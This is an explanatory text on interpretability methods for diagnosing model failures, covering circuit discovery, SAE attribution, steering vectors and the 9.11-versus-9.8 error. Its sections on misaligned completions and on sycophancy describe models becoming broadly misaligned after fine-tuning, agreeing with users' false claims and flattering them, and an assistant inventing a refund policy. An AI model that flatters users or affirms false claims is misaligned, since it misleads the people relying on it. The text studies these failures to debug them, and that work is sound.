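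Each of these connections also shows only that two features are active together, and the steering results apply to the averaged vector, not to any single connection. Still, it is fairly clear that support conversations in which the assistant gave the right policy would be a much better contrast for the 40 failing conversations in the refund case than web pages.

### Contrasting two answers to the same prompt

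An investigator can match the topic and format exactly by contrasting a good and a bad answer that one model gave to the same prompt, since random sampling of words can produce both. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI use such pairs in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to find the features behind a failure.

For each answer, the method estimates how much a feature, active while the model read the prompt, raised the probability of that answer. At one token of the prompt, the estimate is

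$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* the activation, and *ā* the average activation over many other prompts. The gradient *g* measures how the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation, and a lower loss means a more probable answer. Suppose a feature is 3 units stronger than average, and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2 on the bad answer and by 0.05 on the good one. Its attribution is then 0.6 for the bad answer and 0.15 for the good one, a difference of 0.45.

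The model reads the prompt before it writes anything, so the activations on the prompt are the same for both answers and only the gradients differ. A feature that is active because of the topic gets a difference of zero if it contributes equally to both answers, which the web-page contrast could not ensure.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two models. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they steered with the 100 features that had the largest differences, one at a time.

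The features from the paired answers were compared with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model. More of the features from the paired answers could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same feature came first in both sets. Steering with it produced provocative, aggressive text and increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested.

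This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast because the methods differ in two ways. One compares two answers and estimates effects on the output, while the other compares two models and uses only their activations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing attribute the better result to estimating effects, and they may well be right.

The method needs prompts that sometimes produce a good answer, so it can't be used on a failure that happens every time. It also ranks features only by how much they favour the bad answer over the good one. In the refund case, the investigator could rerun one failing conversation until the assistant admits in some runs that it can't find the policy. A feature for the failed lookup would then rank highly only if it favours inventing a number over admitting the problem.

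### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a different circuit always means a different explanation, and found a case where it does not.

The researchers used a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. In the contrast prompt, random words replace the repeated five. The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were. Four conditions each drew words from one frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth, the control, sampled words according to their frequency. The researchers took three samples per condition and found a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

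In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.37, but circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.39, so most of the difference appeared even within a band. Without the same-band figure, someone who compared only the lists of connections could easily conclude that the model has separate machinery for rare words, especially since circuits for rarer words were larger.

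To test what the differing connections do, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections handled rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band where they were found and by 0.733 on the others, which is 97% as much. Across the five models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

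Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*, meaning that circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute. They think it arises because the model has several routes to the same result. Their algorithm goes through the connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. It therefore keeps some routes and drops others, and small differences between prompts can determine which ones it keeps.

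A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remained on the circuits' own band. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the removed signals with zeros instead of signals from the contrast prompts, so it may be another effect of the contrast. However, zeros damaged the three larger models so badly that little accuracy was left to compare.

When the main tests were repeated on subject–verb agreement, again changing only how common the words were, connections specific to one frequency band helped on other bands 94% to 99% as much as on their own. This is compatible with the near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small, because the sentence structure also changed there. But it shows that low overlap alone isn't enough to tell whether two templates use different mechanisms.

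### A control with two real mechanisms

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the prompt's final word and copies the word that followed it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a table it memorised in training.

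Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers switched off groups of components to check that the rules used different parts of the network. In six models, switching off most of the attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised table, and switching off the blocks between them did the reverse.

The same procedure then gave clearly different results from the word-frequency experiment:

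| | Same rule, new sample | Different rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of connections | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of the transferred circuit | about 1.00 | 0.58 |

The benefit from rule-specific connections didn't transfer either. On the other rule, these connections gave −6% of the benefit they gave on their own rule, compared with at least 81% in the word-frequency experiments. An accuracy of 0.58 is also only slightly better than guessing, which would get about 0.5 because the scoring compares one rule's answer with the other's.

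The control shows that the procedure can detect two mechanisms when they are almost entirely separate. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the procedure would detect mechanisms that compete or partly overlap in an ordinary language model, which is probably more common in investigations.

### Testing connections or whole components

The result also depends on how strictly the researcher isolates the circuit when running it. Suppose component A sends signals to B, C and D, and of these connections, the circuit includes only the one from A to B. In *edge-level* evaluation, only that connection carries its normal signal, while C and D receive A's signal from the contrast run. In *source-level* evaluation, all three connections carry their normal signals because A belongs to the circuit.

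Source-level evaluation therefore tests a larger circuit than the one the algorithm found. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference for the connections shared by all five conditions. Those connections alone reached an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level, depending on the model. The difference was largest in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at 0.85.

This matters a lot for comparisons between circuits, because if nearly every circuit scores well at source level, nearly every one will also seem to work on other prompts, even if its selected connections would fail there. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level evaluation. They also recommend extracting the circuit at least three times per condition to find out which connections recur.

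### Running each circuit on the other's prompts

As a working rule, different-looking circuits show different mechanisms only if each fails on the other's prompts. Suppose the refund investigator finds one circuit using prompts where customers wrote "refund" and another using prompts where they wrote "money back", and the two barely overlap. The investigator can run both circuits at edge level on new prompts with each wording. The table shows three possible sets of faithfulness scores.

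| "Refund" circuit on "refund" | "Refund" circuit on "money back" | "Money back" circuit on "money back" | "Money back" circuit on "refund" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | no evidence of different mechanisms |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.10 | probably different mechanisms |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.80 | one circuit may just be broader |

A real example of the last row comes from the largest Pythia model, where circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 72% on the rarer words. The circuits from the rarer bands were larger and contained most of the connections in the others, so the one-way failure didn't require a second mechanism.

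For the agreement templates in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues report this kind of test on only one pair of prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", whose circuits had an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, favouring the correct form by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model. By the working rule, this is a one-way failure between two circuits that each came from a single prompt. The templates may plausibly use different mechanisms, but that claim needs the same test in both directions with many prompts from each group.

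A circuit can also fail to transfer because it never reproduced the model's behaviour well, even on the prompts used to find it. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a prompt for which the standard method couldn't find a circuit that did so. Circuits found from randomly chosen paraphrases of that prompt did reproduce the model's behaviour on the original. The table therefore includes each circuit's score on the prompts used to find it. If that score is low, the circuit's failure on other prompts isn't evidence of a second mechanism.

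The model may have more than one mechanism even if a circuit transfers successfully. If two independent routes each supply the "60" regardless of the customer's wording, a circuit built from either route will work on both groups of prompts. Switching off one route may then change nothing, so the investigator should also switch off both together.

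## When one visible failure has several causes

The model may also reach the "60" by different routes in different conversations. Suppose the policy lookup failed in only 20 of the 40 refund conversations, and in the other 20 it returned an outdated page with a 60-day limit. The customers all got the same wrong number. *Mechanistic heterogeneity* means that several causes, inside the model or in the system around it, produce what looks like one failure.

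An investigator who averages over all 40 conversations can easily miss this. Suppose they score four connections and keep the three with the largest averages, ignoring the sign:

| Connection | Failed lookup | Outdated page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, supplies a typical return period | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| B, copies a number from the page | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| C, responds to the word "refunds" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
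| D, reads the status of the lookup | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The circuit consists of A, B and C, although no conversation uses both A and B. Connection D matters in every conversation, but it is missing from the circuit because it makes "60" more likely in half of them and less likely in the rest, so its effects cancel out when averaged.

Averaging also hides rare causes. If only two of the 40 conversations involved an outdated page, B would average 0.70 × 2/40 = 0.035. A circuit without B might score 0.9 on the other 38 conversations and 0 on those two, for an average faithfulness of 0.855, which is still above the usual target of 0.8.

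### A faithful circuit made of two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by deliberately mixing two tasks, arithmetic (such as "10 + 50 =") and *entity binding*. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in each box, and the model has to name the object in one of them.

They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three sets of 600 prompts, each time keeping the top 5% of connections. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts per task:

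| Prompts used to find the circuit | Arithmetic | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect that there were two mechanisms.

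Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections also appear in the single-task circuits. 28% are in both, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are about the same size, the mixed one contains only about 43% of the arithmetic circuit, yet it is just as faithful on arithmetic. Apparently, most of the arithmetic circuit was not needed for this faithfulness score, which left room for a second mechanism.

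The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. In GPT-2, the researchers mixed a task about names with one about continuing a repeated sequence. A circuit found only from sequence prompts scored −0.47 on the name task. When name prompts made up 30% of the mixture, the circuit was 88% as faithful on the name task as a circuit found for that task alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful.

Mixing doesn't always happen. With an older and cruder way of estimating the scores, the half-and-half circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively covered only one task. Rai and colleagues therefore say only that mixing can happen without the faithfulness score revealing it. The one-sided result is probably less dangerous than mixing, because the investigator could at least tell from an average of about 0.4 that something is missing.

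### Variants of a single task

A more realistic worry than confusing sums with boxes is that the model uses different mechanisms for prompts with the same label, so Rai and colleagues also wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For example, they changed the number of boxes, or where the box being asked about appears in the list. In the name task, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to somebody, and should answer "Mary". One variant replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

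They ran each variant's circuit on the other's prompts for 136 pairs across three models. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit scored worse than the variant's own circuit by more than a noise margin, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The median margin was 5.6 percentage points.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
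| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one circuit may just be broader than the other, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. The margin for failure is only 6 points, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.83 counts, but some drops were much larger. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

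The totals are weak evidence of how common heterogeneity is in general, since 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding. Overlap again predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction.

### Grouping the prompts first

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose, *data-driven circuit discovery*, adds one stage before the usual search. Their version works like this:

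1. Score every connection separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's list of marks to 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm to put prompts with similar lists in the same group.
4. Find a circuit for each group with an existing method.

In the invented refund example, the conversations with a failed lookup would have A, C and D marked, and those with an outdated page would have B, C and D. The algorithm could separate the two groups without anybody labelling them. D would also reappear, because its positive and negative scores would no longer be averaged together.

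When the researchers mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. But in GPT-2 the algorithm split the prompts from two tasks into seven groups, so the number of groups can't be used as a count of mechanisms.

Within a single task, the method worked best on the seven pairs whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction. All the name prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The results for the circuits were less clear-cut. Different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Randomly chosen groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For pairs whose circuits transferred in at least one direction, the method wasn't consistently better than a random split.

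Results like these are a good reason to treat the groups as hypotheses, as Rai and colleagues do. The grouping depends on estimated scores and on several settings of the clustering algorithm. In the within-task tests, the researchers also had to supply the number of groups because the automatic rule made too many. An investigator wouldn't know that number. A model can also use different connections for the same computation on different prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found with rare and common words. So the investigator still has to read the conversations in each group, work out what distinguishes them, and check that the groups' circuits differ more than those of random groups.

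Forty conversations may also be too few, since the researchers used 1,000 prompts per mixture. With so few, it probably makes more sense to group the conversations by something already in the logs, such as whether the lookup returned an error, and find a separate circuit for each group.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

An investigator who has found a direction for a failure will usually test it by steering and report the average change in the failure rate. The failure rate can fall on average even if steering makes the failure more likely on many prompts.

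In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in Llama2-7B chat. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each dataset, they averaged the difference between the model's activations on answers that showed the behaviour and on answers that didn't. They then added this vector to the activations while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how much it changed the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour.

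The researchers built the vectors from seven prompt formats, and the average effect across the datasets was positive for every format. But the lean moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. For example, if 67 of 100 questions gain 2 points and 33 lose 1, the average gain is (134 − 33)/100 = 1.01 points, and reporting only that figure would make the result look like a success.

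Some of these reversals may be tiny, since the researchers counted any drop at all. They also don't necessarily reveal a second mechanism for the behaviour. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had earlier found datasets where almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. It could explain much of the variation by how the question presented the desired option, which has more to do with multiple-choice questions than with the behaviour.

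Still, Braun and colleagues found a link to heterogeneity, with fewer reversals when the individual differences in a dataset pointed in similar directions. When the differences point in many directions, their average may describe none of them well.

Collecting more examples doesn't solve this. With 200 to 500 training examples, steering vectors from different samples of the same dataset had a cosine similarity above 0.99, even for datasets where steering was unreliable. Large random samples of a dataset contain its different causes in about the same proportions, so their averages agree however many causes there are. Resampling is therefore useful for ruling out chance differences between samples, but agreement between samples doesn't show that the failure has a single cause.

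A forum note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes a case from circuit research. One SAE feature's average effect over the whole dataset made it seem important for the name task, but it was involved only in prompts that mentioned the giver before the recipient. The note recommends reporting the variance next to the average. The variance helps, but a large one can have other explanations, and it doesn't show which prompts differ. In the refund case, the investigator has only 40 conversations and could list the effect on each one.

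### Splitting sycophancy and hallucination

Sometimes a single name for a failure covers several behaviours that may have different causes. People call a model sycophantic both when it agrees with a false claim and when it flatters the user. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether these behaviours have the same internal representation.

They used sums and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They then independently varied whether the user's stated belief was true and whether the answer contained praise. This gave them directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. Each direction was a difference between two averages, like the refusal direction.

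In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The praise direction's cosine similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout the network.

Steering gave similar results. Adding the direction for false agreement raised that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed each of the other two by no more than 1.0 on average. Adding the direction for praise raised praise by 9.3 points and changed the others by no more than 0.4. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering raised praise by 38.8 points and changed another behaviour by 7.9.

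The steering results are evidence that the first direction doesn't simply represent false statements, which would be one explanation if the two kinds of agreement differed only in whether the claim is true. If it did, steering with it should also have made the model reject users' correct claims, and it rarely did.

Other researchers had already reduced "sycophancy" with a single direction, which is compatible with its having separate mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behavior in the mixture. If praise lies along (1, 0) and false agreement along (0, 1), an even mixture gives (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting that reduces both. So one fix can work on several causes at once, much as one circuit was faithful to both arithmetic and entity binding.

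The data were deliberately artificial. Steering towards false agreement was still selective on questions that invite common misconceptions, where the intended effect was 4.5 times the largest side effect, although there was no check that the model knew the answers. There was no comparable natural test for praise. Separate directions also don't rule out a single explanation for why the model learned to be sycophantic, since people who rate answers in training might reward both agreement and flattery.

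Researchers have divided hallucinations into types in several ways, and the type matters a lot for detection. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on what the model has learned about the subject from those that don't. An example of the first kind might be naming the city where a physicist worked when asked for their birthplace. According to the paper, such answers come from nearly the same recall process as correct ones, so a detector that reads the model's internal state has little basis for telling them apart.

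The detector's score therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test set. Suppose it catches 90% of the false answers unconnected to what the model knows about the subject, and 20% of those that draw on that knowledge. If the unconnected ones make up 80% of the test set, it catches 76% overall. If they make up 20%, it catches 34%. Neither overall figure shows that the detector misses 80% of the false answers that draw on the model's knowledge.

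Other studies classify errors by whether the model has the right answer available. *HACK* (2025) concentrates on false answers that conflict with what the model knows. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) rephrases the prompt and calls the error a *semantic illusion* if an equivalent wording produces the correct answer, or a *confabulation* if the error recurs under every wording. An investigator who keeps only the prompts that fail under every wording, because they are the easiest to study, excludes semantic illusions before looking inside the model. The test can also misclassify errors, since a model that chooses between "30" and "60" at random will sometimes be right after a rephrasing without knowing the answer.

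### Three faults behind one wave of complaints

Several causes can also lie outside the model. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse or inconsistent answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation, but the company eventually traced the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

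Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, shows the order in which the company found the causes. On 9 September it announced that it had fixed two unrelated bugs. One had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger effect from 29 August. The other had affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. Users had also complained about Claude Opus 4.1, which wasn't listed as affected by either bug, and the company kept investigating. On 12 September it reported that it had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations, and on 17 September it published a postmortem.

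The overlap delayed the diagnosis because the bugs produced different symptoms, on different hardware and at different rates, so the reports didn't point to any one cause. According to a summary of the postmortem, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the earliest bug sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first and 16% at its peak. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some people therefore had trouble repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

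Between 26 August and 4 September, at least two of the bugs affected Sonnet 4 at once. Anyone who compared good and bad answers from those days would have been looking for a common factor that didn't exist. Fixing one bug would have left many complaints unresolved, which could easily have made a correct diagnosis look wrong. Since none of the bugs was in the model's weights, tracing a circuit on a healthy server wouldn't have explained any of the complaints.

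Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
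| Instruction in the system prompt to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Sorting the complaints by symptom would have helped only partly, because one cause could produce several symptoms. The deletion bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes it also caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in a cache. Comparing sessions that had been idle for an hour with those that hadn't would have isolated the bug much better, but an investigator would have had little reason to try this before suspecting that idle time mattered.

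## A worked case: explaining why a model said 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Studying a single prompt keeps an investigator from mixing up several causes, but it doesn't show how widely the explanation applies. One example is the well-known error of saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.8.

In July 2024, a singer with 13.8% of the votes on a Chinese television show beat one with 13.11%, and some viewers joked that 13.11 was the larger number. People then asked chatbots similar questions. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI all answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9.

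Newer models no longer seem to make this error. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a one-question poll, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered correctly. The error is still a useful case because researchers have offered several explanations for it, based on different prompts.

### A repair at layer 10

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation, based on one older model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sandoval asked the model "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" 1,000 times in each of three formats. The plain format, which only adds "Answer:" after the question, never produced the error. The question-and-answer format, which puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" on the next line, always did. The model's official chat format produced it 95% of the time according to one passage in the paper and 100% according to others.

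Sandoval then patched activations from the plain run into the question-and-answer run. Copying a whole layer turned the output into gibberish. Copying only the attention part of layer 10 gave the right answer in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, while copying it at layer 9 or 11 failed. Copying in the other direction caused the error every time. For this question, the attention at layer 10 seems both necessary and sufficient for the error.

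The paper also reports that any 8 of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads can repair the error, that 7 never can, and that odd-numbered heads never help. This would be very surprising, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary and nothing in the architecture treats even and odd heads differently. The reported details are also hard to reconcile. A figure caption gives single even heads a success rate of 100%, while a table gives single heads 0%. Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times, as the paper describes, would take about 6.6 million runs, but the paper reports more than 3,000 trials and four to five hours of computing time.

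One discrepancy affects the contrast between prompts, since an appendix lists the question-and-answer wording as the prompt that works. NYU Tandon's summary, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, reports a 60% improvement in accuracy, but in the paper 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace before the repair worked.

### Five pairs of numbers

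Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers:

| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | correct | error | works |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | correct | correct | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | correct | correct | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | correct | correct | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | error | fails |

The error clearly appears in two pairs, and the repair works in one of them. The text nevertheless reports that the repair succeeds whenever the error appears and gives the figure as "80% of tested pairs". An appendix counts four of five pairs as successes. Perhaps the 80% includes the three pairs the model got right without the repair.

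Sandoval suggests that the repair fails on 10.9 and 10.11 because the model splits two-digit numbers into tokens differently. That seems unlikely, since Llama 3's vocabulary has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "10" is one token, just as "9" is. A simpler possibility is that the model gave no clear answer for this pair in the plain format, so there was no correct run to copy from. In that case, the pair provides little evidence for or against the repair.

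The three correct pairs are a bigger problem for the explanation because they use the same question-and-answer format, so the format alone can't cause the error. Sandoval identifies a sparse autoencoder feature as a detector of that format and reports that it was about 1.5 times as strong in the failing run. But any feature that detects "Q:" should be stronger when the prompt contains "Q:", whether or not the answer is wrong. An investigator could measure the feature on the question about 8.7 and 8.12. If it is just as strong there, something about the numbers must also matter.

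### Why 1,000 runs can count as one

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair's success rate. This matches a common rule of thumb that if all *n* independent trials succeed, the lower limit is 1 − 3/*n*. With 1,000 trials, that is 99.7%.

The trials weren't independent, though. Sandoval set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked its highest-scoring token. He also fixed the random seed and ran one prompt at a time. Under those settings, the same prompt should give the same answer every time. The other 999 runs are a useful quick check that the software is repeatable, but they don't show how the model answers other questions. The 95% error rate for the chat format is odd, because identical runs should fail either always or never. The paper also lists error rates such as 95% and 25% for other models after ten runs each, but ten runs can only give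 multiples of 10%.

The *design effect* is a standard correction for observations that come in groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces it to the statistician Kish and applies it to repeated answers:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that is between prompts. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are equivalent to. At temperature zero, repeated runs of one prompt never differ, so ρ is 1. The first row of the table is Sandoval's case, and the others are invented examples at a higher temperature.

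| Prompts | Runs per prompt | ρ | Design effect | Total runs | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.3 | 150.7 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1,000 | 455 |

Running the same 20 prompts ten times as often adds the equivalent of only two or three independent observations, while spreading the original 1,000 runs over 200 prompts adds almost 400. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of tests of code-writing models, therefore recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot, then spending most of the remaining budget on new problems.

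A claim about decimal comparisons in general has to be tested on a sample of the number pairs that the model gets wrong. Repairing one pair out of two gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the success rate. Even this interval overstates the evidence, because it treats the two pairs as random draws from all failing pairs. Sandoval searched through the layers until one, layer 10, repaired 9.8 and 9.11, so success on that pair isn't an independent test of layer 10.

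Whether two prompts count as separate observations depends on the claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts all paraphrases of a question as one unit because they share its topic and difficulty. Twenty rewordings of the question about 9.8 and 9.11 would likewise provide little evidence about other numbers. They would provide more evidence about formats, for which Sandoval has only one example of each kind.

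### Digits, magnitudes and Bible verses

Sandoval presents the study as providing the missing trace for an earlier hypothesis that models store numbers digit by digit. The hypothesis comes from *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024), which studied Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Levy and Geva gave the models bare whole numbers and trained probes that map each digit to a point on a circle, like the hours on a ten-hour clock. The probes recovered every digit correctly about 91% of the time, while a probe for the number as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time.

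To test whether Llama uses these digits, the researchers gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Flipping the 7 turns it into a 2, so the answer should become 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement, and came close in about half. The researchers also asked Llama to compare whole numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It made mistakes on 3–8% of pairs, and numbers that were close together weren't consistently harder.

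Levy and Geva did not test 9.8 and 9.11, and they leave fractions to future work. Their finding could help explain the error if the model also compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, and so ranks 11 above 8. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, explains the error similarly, but in terms of tokens. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B writes out this whole-number comparison when comparing 9.11 and 9.8, though its written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

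The digit account can't be the full explanation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In all five of Sandoval's pairs, the digits after the point form a larger whole number in the smaller decimal (12 against 7, 85 against 9, 25 against 4), yet the model got three of the pairs right in both formats. The digit account and the layer-10 account can both be true, since one describes how the model stores numbers and the other describes where the format changes what it does with them. But even together they don't explain why the model fails on the pair with 9.11 and not on the pair with 8.12.

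Transluce, an AI research lab, offered a possible explanation in 2024. According to Sandoval, the lab used the 9.8 and 9.11 question to demonstrate Monitor, a tool for inspecting neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and found groups of neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so a model that partly treats the numbers as verses or dates could well call 9.11 larger. Suppressing these neurons reduced the error rate by 21%, so they seem to contribute to the error without fully explaining it. Sandoval notes that the online tool supports only the question-and-answer format.

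This account competes with the digit account as an explanation of why 11 beats 8, but it is compatible with the repair at layer 10. The question-and-answer format might make the model rely more on the verse or date reading, and this might happen in the attention at layer 10. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) makes the general idea more plausible. It finds that models blend two readings of the same digits, as a number and as a string of characters, and that context can shift the blend but not remove it.

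Two later studies show how much the mechanism found depends on the numbers chosen. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit whole numbers. It found that the model encodes each number's size along a single direction, adds the two encodings together and compares them with about a dozen neurons. This doesn't directly contradict the explanation that models represent digits separately, because the study used a different model and only pairs whose first digits differ. The first digit determines the answer in those pairs, so they are not a good test of whether the model compares whole values or leading digits.

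In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested the same Llama model as Sandoval. Their prompt also used "Q:" and "A:" but began with one solved example. When one number was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² against 580, the model answered correctly 55% of the time, while a probe on its activations ranked the numbers correctly 95% of the time. They report in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. If those numbers resembled the rest of the dataset, they were randomly drawn and had at least two digits before the decimal point, so few pairs would have differed only in the decimals. An investigator using that test set would have concluded that the 9.11 error doesn't exist.

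Their probe result also raises the possibility that the model internally ranks 9.8 and 9.11 correctly but loses that ranking before it produces its answer.

### Prompts that would separate the accounts

Most of these questions are cheap to test on the original model. Each row of the table changes one thing about the failing prompt:

| Change | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.74 | 9.74 is neither a date nor a Bible verse, but 74 is more than 8. An error here favours the whole-number reading. |
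| 9.80 and 9.11 | The whole-number reading now gives the right answer, because 80 is more than 11. A remaining error favours associations with 9.11. |
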